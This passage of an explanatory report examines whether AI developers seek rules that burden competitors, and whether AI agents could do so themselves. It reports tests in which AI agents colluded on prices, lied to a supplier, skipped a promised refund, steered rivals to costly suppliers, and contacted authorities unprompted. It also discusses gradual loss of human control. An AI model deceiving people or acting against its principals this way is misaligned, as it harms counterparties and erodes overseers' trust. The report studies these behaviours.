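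Slower development could also raise profits for all the leading developers. If developers A and B each spend $10 billion a year on new models mainly to keep up with each other, halving the pace might save each of them $5 billion a year. Neither would gain on the other, and customers would wait longer for better models. This would be closer to collusion than to raising rivals' costs, and a private agreement to slow down could break antitrust law. A and B would also have to keep out newcomers, who could otherwise overtake them.

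Even the choice of how to measure model capabilities could favor one developer. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A developer especially good at reinforcement learning could make its models more useful and still reach the limit later than its competitors. But Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, so the disagreement may be purely technical.

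#### The cost to the companies that ask

Both companies have taken on some of the burden before any law requires it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, in its words "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety.

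These sacrifices suggest that safety is at least part of the motive, since a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have waited for the law. They also give developers a commercial reason to want a law. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to those that don't, and a rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage. OpenAI says that shared rules are needed so that cautious labs are not left behind. The English mill owners who meant to obey the Factory Act had the same reason to want inspectors.

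Some of the warnings come from people with little to gain from protecting the companies. Curi and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Their statements are good evidence that staff sincerely fear the technology, but weaker evidence about the companies' lobbyists, who may have other instructions. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, said in the same article that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

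### Critics of the companies

Critics on the right and the left accuse AI companies of writing rules for their own benefit, but want different remedies. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, makes the competition argument most fully in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He objects to Amodei's proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. He argues that only rich companies could afford the tests and that a ten-person start-up could not keep up with complicated compliance rules.

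Miller's argument depends on whether a law would apply to that start-up. The state laws would not, because it falls below their thresholds, and Amodei's proposal concerns frontier models, which ten people can rarely afford to train. But the start-up could lose its exemption if a legislature lowered the threshold after an accident or an agency interpreted "frontier" broadly, and its investors would have to consider that risk from the beginning.

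In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson compares AI regulation to airline regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which the airlines came to control, approved no new major carriers in 40 years. The comparison would fit a licensing agency that decided who could train a large model, but SB 53 lets any developer enter the market without permission.

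Timothy Carney argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that "capture" is too kind a word, because big business is the "father" of the regulations and does not need to capture them. Adam Thierer similarly argues in R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* that lawmakers know little about AI, so they turn for help to the companies they want to regulate. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) responds to the calls for limits by suggesting that the companies may want to "block new competitors".

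Critics on the left usually want stronger rules, written by someone other than the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning it.

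Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, attacks as "remarkably self-serving" a bill that Anthropic had drafted and was showing to members of Congress in October. According to a Politico report that he quotes, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If Merchant is right, Anthropic probably benefits because the government could seldom act. But a power that officials could rarely use would put little burden on Anthropic's competitors either, so Merchant and Miller are describing opposite kinds of capture, even though both accuse Anthropic.

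Altman's call for an international body to set standards for safety tests met similar suspicion. A commentary from the Economic Security Project says it is fair to object that "the CEO proposing the referee also owns a team", but supports the idea because it could bring more expertise and less politics into the rules.

Some critics have competing interests. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, argued in 2023 that talk of threats to humanity's existence could distract politicians from more immediate harms such as misinformation. If politicians followed his advice, they would probably write fewer rules for large models and more for particular uses of AI, which might be good policy but might also suit Cohere. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture because of such interests.

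### Open models

Restrictions on open models fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than safety-reporting rules do. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run or change it. Many companies can then offer the same model, and competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it.

An open model also limits what other developers can charge. Suppose customers can run an open model for $1 a task, and a better closed model is worth $2 more to them. The closed model's developer can charge up to $3. If a rule adds 50 cents to the cost of running the open model, that limit rises to $3.50. If a rule removes the open model, only competition from other closed models limits the price.

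A safety rule could put open models at a disadvantage without mentioning them. A law might require developers to watch for dangerous uses and cut off anyone responsible. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do this at modest cost, but the developer of an open model cannot, because other people have copies. Meta's open models would have the same problem as a start-up's, so exempting small companies would not remove it.

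In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting "regulatory capture of the AI industry". He argued that fear of AI would lead governments to ban open research. Meta was then the largest American developer of open models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Washington Examiner quotes Amodei telling the Senate that open models were "going down a very dangerous path". It also quotes a French technologist who summarized Amodei's position as a request to "ban my competition".

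Safety is a serious reason to treat open models differently from closed ones. If a developer discovers that its closed model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can block those requests the same day. Nobody can recall an open model, and users can remove its safeguards. This argument is much stronger for the most capable models than for ordinary ones. A rule limited to models found in testing to have dangerous abilities would therefore protect the public while restricting competition less than a general rule.

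### Chip controls and model copying

Support for controls on chip exports is the clearest case of American developers seeking a rule that raises rivals' costs. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The burden on rivals is explicit, because the rule's declared purpose is to make it harder for Chinese organizations to build powerful AI.

Anthropic has supported the controls for years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists them, along with transparency laws, among the policies his company has promoted. In November 2026 he still wanted to keep them, while also calling for cooperation with China on safety. He defends them on political grounds, arguing that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

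American developers could also profit from the controls. Suppose the open model in the earlier example is Chinese, computing makes up 60% of the $1 it costs to run, and the controls make computing 50% more expensive in China. The model would then cost $1.30 to run, and the American developer could charge up to $3.30 instead of $3. But if American companies can run the same model on their own chips, the cost stays at $1, and the controls help the American developer only by delaying the next Chinese model.

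Export controls on chips can also reduce American companies' costs, because chips that Chinese companies can't buy are available to others. In 2025, Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of chips for their data centers, supported it, as did Anthropic. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed it. Each company's position matched its commercial interest, although Anthropic had argued for chip controls on security grounds long before the bill.

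The burden may not last. The Washington Examiner argues that the controls led Beijing to spend billions of dollars on its own chip industry, which now competes with American chipmakers. Salop and Scheffman's model leaves out this kind of adaptation. If Chinese chips become cheap and good enough, American developers will lose their advantage, and Nvidia will have lost many of its customers.

American developers have also asked for action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI made similar complaints to Congress about DeepSeek that month. Stopping distillation would raise copiers' costs, because they would have to do more of the research themselves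 or settle for weaker models.

A rule against distillation is comparable to the fence around Liebeler's orange grove, which few people would call unfair. If distillation is like theft, the rule protects investment in research without excluding honest competitors. Critics answer that AI developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. A broad rule could also stop legitimate start-ups from using a model's answers to train small, specialized ones. The developers' terms of service already restrict customers from using the answers to build competing models, so the wording of any new law would matter a great deal to those start-ups.

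### What studies of capture have found

Researchers have not measured how often AI companies seek rules to burden competitors, but two studies suggest that lobbying for weaker rules is more common. Both studies have limits that make them less informative about the 2026 proposals.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Two of the researchers independently sorted the experts' answers into categories. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems and solutions politicians discuss. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

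Only three of the interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of them the expert doubted that it was happening. One thought that developers had no reason to protect their markets yet because they had not succeeded commercially. That argument is now out of date, since Karpf notes that Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters by September 2026. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars, because the expense would keep newcomers out. That is still a strong argument about start-ups, but it does not apply to rich competitors such as Meta or to Chinese developers.

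The experts gave examples of companies trying to weaken the EU AI Act. Some wanted a broad exemption for open-source models, and others wanted higher computing thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Mistral, a French start-up advised by former government minister Cédric O, was one of the companies seeking an exemption. Small developers can therefore lobby effectively too, especially when a government wants a national champion.

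The researchers did not interview anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. This made it easier for the experts to speak freely, but they could only infer what the companies wanted.

Birhane and colleagues collected 25 news articles from their own reading and 75 from Reuters, published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article and marked which of 27 mechanisms of capture it described, such as lobbying, private meetings or disregard for existing laws. The two most common justifications, that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, appeared in 16% and 15% of the articles.

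The categories were hard to apply. Before discussing their answers, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depended on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of those from Reuters.

None of the 27 mechanisms specifically covers asking for a stricter rule to burden a competitor. A reader who found an example would probably have marked it as lobbying, along with requests for weaker rules. So the study is better evidence that companies often argue against regulation than that they rarely argue for it. Its latest articles also predate the developers' calls to slow down by more than a year.

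### Lobbying and preemption

The number of people lobbying on AI has grown quickly. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, used federal disclosures to identify 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Counting each lobbyist once per client gives 6,110 relationships, 82% of them with businesses or their trade groups.

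The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55, the tax software company Intuit with 51 and Amazon with 48. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 31 largest clients, each of which hired at least 28. Most of these lobbyists also worked on other subjects, and many of their clients use AI rather than develop it. By this count, businesses have far more representation than unions and advocacy groups, but neither the count nor the spending totals show which rules businesses wanted.

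Many of the largest companies have been clearer about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to relieve developers of the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Senator Ted Cruz tried that year to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected this 99 to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center accuses the industry of trying to delay regulation until AI is too widespread to restrain, by suing states, intimidating legislators and adding preemption to bills that Congress has to pass.

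Anthropic took the other side. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium on state laws in 2025, and in February 2026 the company gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had helped fund a rival group that wants a single, lighter national policy.

Federal preemption of state AI laws doesn't fit the theory of raising rivals' costs well, because a company that wanted to burden small competitors would prefer a patchwork of state laws. If following each state's law costs $200,000 a year, following 20 different laws costs $4 million. That is 20% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 million a year and less than 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The larger developer would give up this advantage by asking Congress to replace the state laws.

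The state safety laws differ from this example because they exempt small developers, so overriding them would mainly save money for large ones. But the push to override them is also an ordinary attempt by large companies to cut their own costs. Small developers' costs would stay the same, although they would lose the slight advantage the exemption gives them.

A company can combine the two strategies by asking for a federal law that overrides state laws and sets strict national requirements. The burden on small developers would depend on whether that law kept the states' size thresholds. If a large developer lobbied to remove the thresholds while accepting the same duties itself, that would be much stronger evidence of a plan to burden small rivals than anything in the dispute over SB 53.

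## Could AI agents do this on their own?

AI can already do much of the written work of lobbying, and people use it for that. There is only indirect evidence that an AI agent would use regulation against a competitor on its own initiative. In simulated markets, agents told only to make money have fixed prices and lied to suppliers, but using regulation to burden a rival usually also requires an official to act.

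In the bookkeeping example, AI could help bring about the two-hour review rule in three ways. The owner of the AI service could decide to seek the rule and use AI to write the letters. An agent running the service could work out for itself that the rule would increase profit. Or agents at thousands of companies could each suggest small changes to draft rules that together make human bookkeepers more expensive, without anyone having planned it.

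### People who lobby with AI

In June 2025, the board of the agency that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles voted seven to five to reject fees on new gas appliances, which would have started at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters. The agency usually receives no more than a handful of comments on an item, but opponents of the fees sent more than 20,000 through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing advocacy letters, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation.

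Agency staff contacted a small sample of the people whose names were on the comments. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false. In March 2026, CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* reported that lawmakers had asked California's attorney general to investigate.

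Agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board was under other pressure too. Almost 40 local governments opposed the fees, which a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. The case is some evidence that AI-assisted comments can sway a regulator, but it doesn't show that anyone has used them to raise a rival's costs, because the campaign aimed to stop a rule that would have made gas appliances more expensive.

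People submitted fake comments to regulators before chatbots existed. Public relations firms working for American telecommunications companies sent the federal regulator comments opposing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, in the names of fake and dead people. New York's attorney general later fined companies involved, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023).

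Most people who write to governments with AI's help are probably not part of a campaign. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services that were strained because AI had made it easier to send them longer or more frequent requests. They started with 2,288 candidates and kept a case only if an official or a reputable outside source blamed AI. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 87% of them, people had used AI to write legally sophisticated text. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

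Ten of the 84 cases involved regulatory complaints, the channel a company would most likely use against a competitor. But most of the cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. Only a few involved organized hostile campaigns, mainly against voter registrations or through mass requests for government records. Some of the surges began before the release of ChatGPT, so AI cannot be their only cause.

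Many AI-written submissions achieve little. Schmitz and colleagues report that authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed batches of responses to public consultations, and that Japan also blocked some senders' internet addresses. Officials in Britain have used AI to analyze large numbers of comments on local development plans.

### An agent told only to make money

An agent that ran the AI bookkeeping service would need four things to burden human bookkeepers without instructions to do so:

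- a goal that the burden would serve
- knowledge of which rule would hurt them more than the service
- a way to submit a comment or complaint
- an official who would act on it

#### Would its goal lead it there?

AI agents can find profitable ways to limit competition without being told to cheat. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had AI agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and sales, kept notes for itself and tried to maximize long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, and the agents could not talk to each other, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

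Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives them more freedom in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and in one version it competes with other agents. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, had persuaded its competitors to fix prices. It had also falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else and promised a customer a refund that it never paid.

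The same agent raised its rivals' costs directly. When competitors asked it to recommend suppliers, it sent them to expensive ones and kept its own cheaper suppliers secret. At times it seems to have known it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with a real business. Newer models may also behave differently, since developers can train them to avoid behavior that such tests reveal.

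Agents have also turned to the authorities without being asked. In an early Vending-Bench run, published in 2025, an agent wrongly concluded that its business had closed, treated a $2 daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Anthropic reported the same year that, in tests that encouraged it to act boldly, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote to regulators or journalists when it found evidence of serious fraud by the company it was working for. Neither agent was trying to harm a competitor, and none of these tests gave an agent both a competitor and a regulator that could act against that competitor.

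An agent whose owner measures profit over a short period is more likely to misuse existing rules than to seek new ones. Under the two-hour review rule, a service with 1,000 clients could earn up to $78,000 more a month. But if the rule took two years to pass, an agent that maximized this year's profit would have no reason to ask for it. A complaint that distracted a rival for a few weeks would increase profit much sooner.

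#### Would it know whom a rule hurts?

The first test of AI as a lobbyist gave mediocre results. For *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, John Nay gave a model from late 2022 summaries of bills in Congress and companies' descriptions of their own businesses, and tested whether it could identify which bills might be relevant to which companies. It was right for 75.1% of 485 pairs of bills and companies, compared with 70.9% for always answering "no" and 52.2% for the previous model. The task later became part of *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for AI.

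Nay's model also wrote letters to the bills' sponsors. One letter, for the drug company Alkermes, supported a bill that could have reduced the company's revenue by letting the government negotiate drug prices. The model asked for changes more favorable to Alkermes only after Nay added instructions about profit and competitors. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) found that models could sometimes draft amendments that favored a company without another model identifying the company.

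These results are too old to show what current models can do. A good model today could easily do the calculations in the earlier worked examples, but it might lack the facts they need, such as how many hours human bookkeepers spend on each client and how many clients would leave if the price rose.

#### Could it file by itself?

Anyone can comment on a proposed US federal rule, usually through a public website. But Schmitz and colleagues found no clear evidence of agents navigating government websites on their own. In almost all of their cases, AI wrote the text and a person handled the other steps.

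Autonomous filing could be more common than this suggests. Officials can often recognize AI writing in a long letter, but a form with short answers looks much the same whether a person or an agent fills it out. Identity checks and required appointments would stop some agents, though a company could have an employee complete those steps.

#### Would an official act?

US agencies are not supposed to treat comments as votes. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes that the law on federal rulemaking does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments in federal jobs, say that a large number of comments can hide the few useful ones.

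*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on whether public comments change rules. Mass comment campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules, and large-scale studies find at best a weak link between what comments request and what rules contain. Businesses and other well-resourced commenters do seem to have disproportionate influence. A study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment only to explain why they rejected it.

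Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued data and technical recommendations. But Tran and colleagues found that in 2,664 substantive comments on AI policy, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. An AI system that searched the research literature could improve a company's comments, as long as it did not invent sources.

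The Los Angeles case suggests that the number of messages matters more to some regulators than to others. Elected politicians and their appointees sat on that board, and they had more reason than a federal agency's technical staff to worry about 20,000 angry messages. An agent would be most likely to sway an official who cared about public opinion and had no time to check whether the public had written the messages.

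### Persuading the public

AI could also influence officials by changing voters' minds. It does this better than skilled people, at least in text conversations with willing participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The table compares the results with those of people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

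| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

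In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

AI's effect on opinion mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. Officials would probably be harder to persuade than these participants, because AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and few officials would agree to a long conversation with a company's chatbot.

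Covert persuasion in everyday use is much weaker. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 registered voters use a chatbot they built. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert arguments did have a detectable effect on a broader measure of opinion, but it was only a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

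The chatbot seldom had a good opportunity to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject come up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

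Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because AI companies have an interest in it. An AI developer that secretly used its chatbot to promote a rule against human bookkeepers would have a harder task, since most people rarely discuss bookkeeping rules with a chatbot. The developer would also risk losing customers over a rule few cared about. However, the experiment tested only a restrained instruction to an existing model. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, although outsiders might detect this by checking its answers.

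Developers may gain another source of influence if their competitors come to depend on AI for lobbying. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could flow to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. For example, a bookkeepers' association might have to write its objections with a model from the developer it opposed. If the model wrote weaker arguments against rules that helped its developer, the association might not notice.

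### When filing costs almost nothing

The ease of writing with AI matters most where a government must process whatever it receives, because even a failed submission can then be a burden. Kommersant (2026) summarized a report in The Guardian that people in Britain can write a complaint with a chatbot in seconds, while staff spend a great deal of time studying and answering it. A caseworker for a Labour politician said that AI had played some part in half of the emails her office received.

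Suppose that a business can file a complaint with a licensing board about a competing bookkeeper, who must then answer it. For every $10 that she spends on the answer, the business gains $1, because she has less time for clients and some of them switch. Ignoring any penalty for an abusive complaint, the profit from filing depends on who has AI:

| | Cost of filing | Cost of answering | Filer's gain in business | Filer's profit |
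|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has AI | $600 | $1,000 | $100 | −$500 |
| Only the filer has AI | $5 | $1,000 | $100 | $95 |
| Both have AI | $5 | $50 | $5 | $0 |

When only the filer has AI, filing complaints against competitors becomes profitable where it used to lose money, and the filer can repeat it against many of them. Complaints against 1,000 bookkeepers would cost $5,000 instead of $600,000. The tactic stops being profitable if the bookkeepers also have AI.

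The bookkeeper's cost may not fall to $50, because she might have to explain decisions she never wrote down. If her answer still cost $300, the filer would make $25 on each complaint. A board that required her to attend a hearing would also add a cost AI could not reduce.

But bookkeepers can also file complaints for $5. If each of the 1,000 filed one against the AI service, the service would spend $50,000 answering them, even at $50 each. A large company with many competitors could therefore lose more than it gained. It would also have more to lose if the board discovered that its complaints were baseless.

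The board can end the profit by charging a fee. A $100 fee raises the cost of filing to $105, more than the filer gains even from a bookkeeper without AI. But it also discourages a client who wants to report a genuine $80 mistake. Schmitz and colleagues describe this trade-off across government services. Fees and similar obstacles are quick to introduce and usually work, but they burden poorer and more vulnerable people most. Governments had added such obstacles in 17% of the 84 cases and introduced their own AI tools in 25%.

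Cheap writing can also help opponents of a costly rule. In the earlier lobbying example, each of 100 small firms lost about $1.16 under the rule, too little to justify writing a letter. If a letter costs ten cents, each firm has a reason to object on its own. Nay similarly suggested in 2023 that AI could make lobbying more affordable for nonprofits and individual citizens. He added that campaign donations, which AI does not make cheaper, probably matter more than letters.

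### Many agents and no plan

Policy could also shift through many small, uncoordinated suggestions, a possibility Nay called a "slow drift." Suppose that 10,000 companies use similar AI models to comment on draft rules, and the models tend to recommend detailed written records because software can produce them easily. Each suggestion might be reasonable, but if regulators adopted many of them, human bookkeepers would face more paperwork than their automated competitors, even though no company had asked for that result. A rapid drift is unlikely, at least in US federal agencies, because comments are only weakly linked to final rules.

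*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader argument that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of the economy. Workers can strike, consumers can refuse to buy, and governments need people who earn money and pay taxes. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence.

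Economic power could then turn into political power. Companies that profited from replacing workers would have more money to spend on changing laws and public opinion to favor further replacement, which would increase their profits if it succeeded. Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in a permanent loss of human control, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

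Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems, according to the paper, operate in a "regulatory vacuum." These existing burdens would favor AI for as long as governments were slow to regulate it, even if no company asked for new burdens on human labor. "Vacuum" was already too strong a word when the paper appeared in January 2025, because laws reserved many legal and medical tasks for licensed people. It is even less accurate now that states have passed laws on AI therapy and on the most advanced models.

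Governments also still have a financial reason to protect jobs. In the earlier tax example, the bookkeeper brought in much more tax than the AI service that replaced her. This reason would weaken if governments learned to raise enough money from AI.

An informal critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether people in general would lose control. If AI systems earned no wages, income would go to the people who owned the computers and companies, and governments could heavily tax any wages the systems did earn. The critique accepts that a few people might end up with most of the power, but argues that the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would be unlikely to let themselves be displaced. If AI reliably did what its owners wanted, they could ask it to warn them of the danger, and they would be few enough to agree on a response.

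The critique also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to find solutions with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful because the institutions needed to respond would be losing their independence at the same time. Unions and professional associations can still win laws against AI competition, as Illinois's therapists did. That favors the critique, but AI has not yet replaced most of the workers whose money and votes help win such laws.

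Even if the critique is right that some people would stay in control, most workers might not be among them. A bookkeeper who owned no shares in AI companies would have little influence whether AI systems or a small group of investors made the decisions. Who holds control matters more for the remedy. Taxes and wider share ownership could address concentrated ownership, but if AI systems came to control the wealth, governments would also have to limit what those systems could own and decide.

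## What in law and politics stands in the way?

US antitrust law seldom stops a company from seeking a rule that hurts its competitors, because the Supreme Court protects attempts to persuade the government whatever their purpose. Politics is the larger obstacle. Many of an AI developer's customers also employ people, so a rule that made human labor more expensive would raise their costs, and the people a rule would burden can organize against it.

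### The right to lobby against a competitor

The protection, called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, is named after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railroads that had hired a publicity firm to turn voters and lawmakers against long-distance trucking. The firm had disguised its material as the work of independent citizens' groups. The Court ruled for the railroads, holding that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, regulates business rather than politics, and that companies may ask for laws even if they hope to destroy a competitor. The Pennington coal case extended the protection to lobbying government officials.

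Antitrust law would therefore allow the AI bookkeeping service to campaign for the two-hour review rule even if its emails showed that it wanted to ruin human bookkeepers. Sending comments in the names of people who never agreed to them might break laws against fraud or impersonation, but probably not antitrust law. Antitrust law also would not prohibit a state legislature from adopting the rule.

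The protection has limits, and losing it does not make a company liable. Someone still has to prove an antitrust violation.

| Conduct | Does the doctrine protect it? | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| An AI service lobbies for the review rule | Yes | Nobody, under antitrust law |
| Its agent files 1,000 complaints without checking the facts | Probably not | The service |
| AI services pack a vote at a private standards body | Probably not | The services |
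| An AI-heavy insurer and a union agree on competitors' wages | No | Both |
| AI developers privately agree to delay their models | No | The developers |

### Baseless complaints and the agents that file them

The doctrine does not cover a "sham," in which a company uses a legal process to hurt a competitor and does not care about the result. The Supreme Court set a two-part test in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), after a hotel operator accused film studios of suing it for copyright infringement only to block competition. A lawsuit is a sham if:

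- no reasonable person could realistically expect to win it, and
- the company that filed it meant to hurt a competitor through the process itself, such as by causing expense and delay.

A court considers the company's purpose in suing only if no reasonable person could have expected the lawsuit to succeed. The studios lost their copyright case, but they had reasonable grounds for bringing it, so their motives did not matter.

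AI could make the first part harder to prove. In the earlier example, an agent files $5 complaints with a licensing board. It could probably find something arguable in most bookkeepers' work, such as a late filing or an unexplained correction, so no single complaint would be baseless.

Some appeals courts use a looser test for a series of filings and ask whether the company had a policy of filing without regard to merit in order to harass a competitor. In *USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council* (1994), the unions were protected because they had won more than half of 29 proceedings. In 2013, another appeals court let a lawsuit go ahead against unions that had succeeded in only one of 14 proceedings. If the licensing board upheld 30 of the agent's 1,000 complaints, the service would have trouble defending the rest.

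The bookkeepers could still lose, because a company that acts alone generally violates the Sherman Act only if it has a monopoly or a dangerous probability of getting one. An AI service with 5% of the market has neither, however many complaints it files. The bookkeepers would have to rely on state laws against malicious legal proceedings or interference with business, but many states protect people who complain to a licensing board in good faith.

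If a court found a violation, the business that ran the agent would be the obvious defendant, because software cannot own property or pay damages. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still raise other defenses. The developer of the underlying model would probably escape antitrust liability unless it had helped plan the complaints.

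It is less clear whose purpose would count if an AI agent, not a person, decided to file the complaints. A court could look at the owner's instructions, the agent's records of its plans, and what the owner did after learning about the complaints. An owner who let the complaints continue would find it hard to claim innocence.

### Private standards and licensing boards

Companies can also lose their protection by manipulating a private organization whose standards governments adopt. A private fire safety association writes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980, before the association voted on whether to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join and vote against it. The proposal failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the doctrine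 did not protect Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel pipe for electrical wiring, from liability to a maker of plastic pipe.

AI services would take the same risk if they enrolled hundreds of employees in an accounting association to vote for the two-hour review, but they could safely ask a legislature for the same rule. The Court did not object to industry experts writing standards on the merits, as long as the association's procedures keep interested companies from biasing the result.

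AI safety standards could raise a similar problem. AI developers share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI but no start-ups. If the members designed a test that start-ups could not afford and the cloud companies among them refused to host untested models, a start-up could sue without having to show that anyone had filed a sham complaint.

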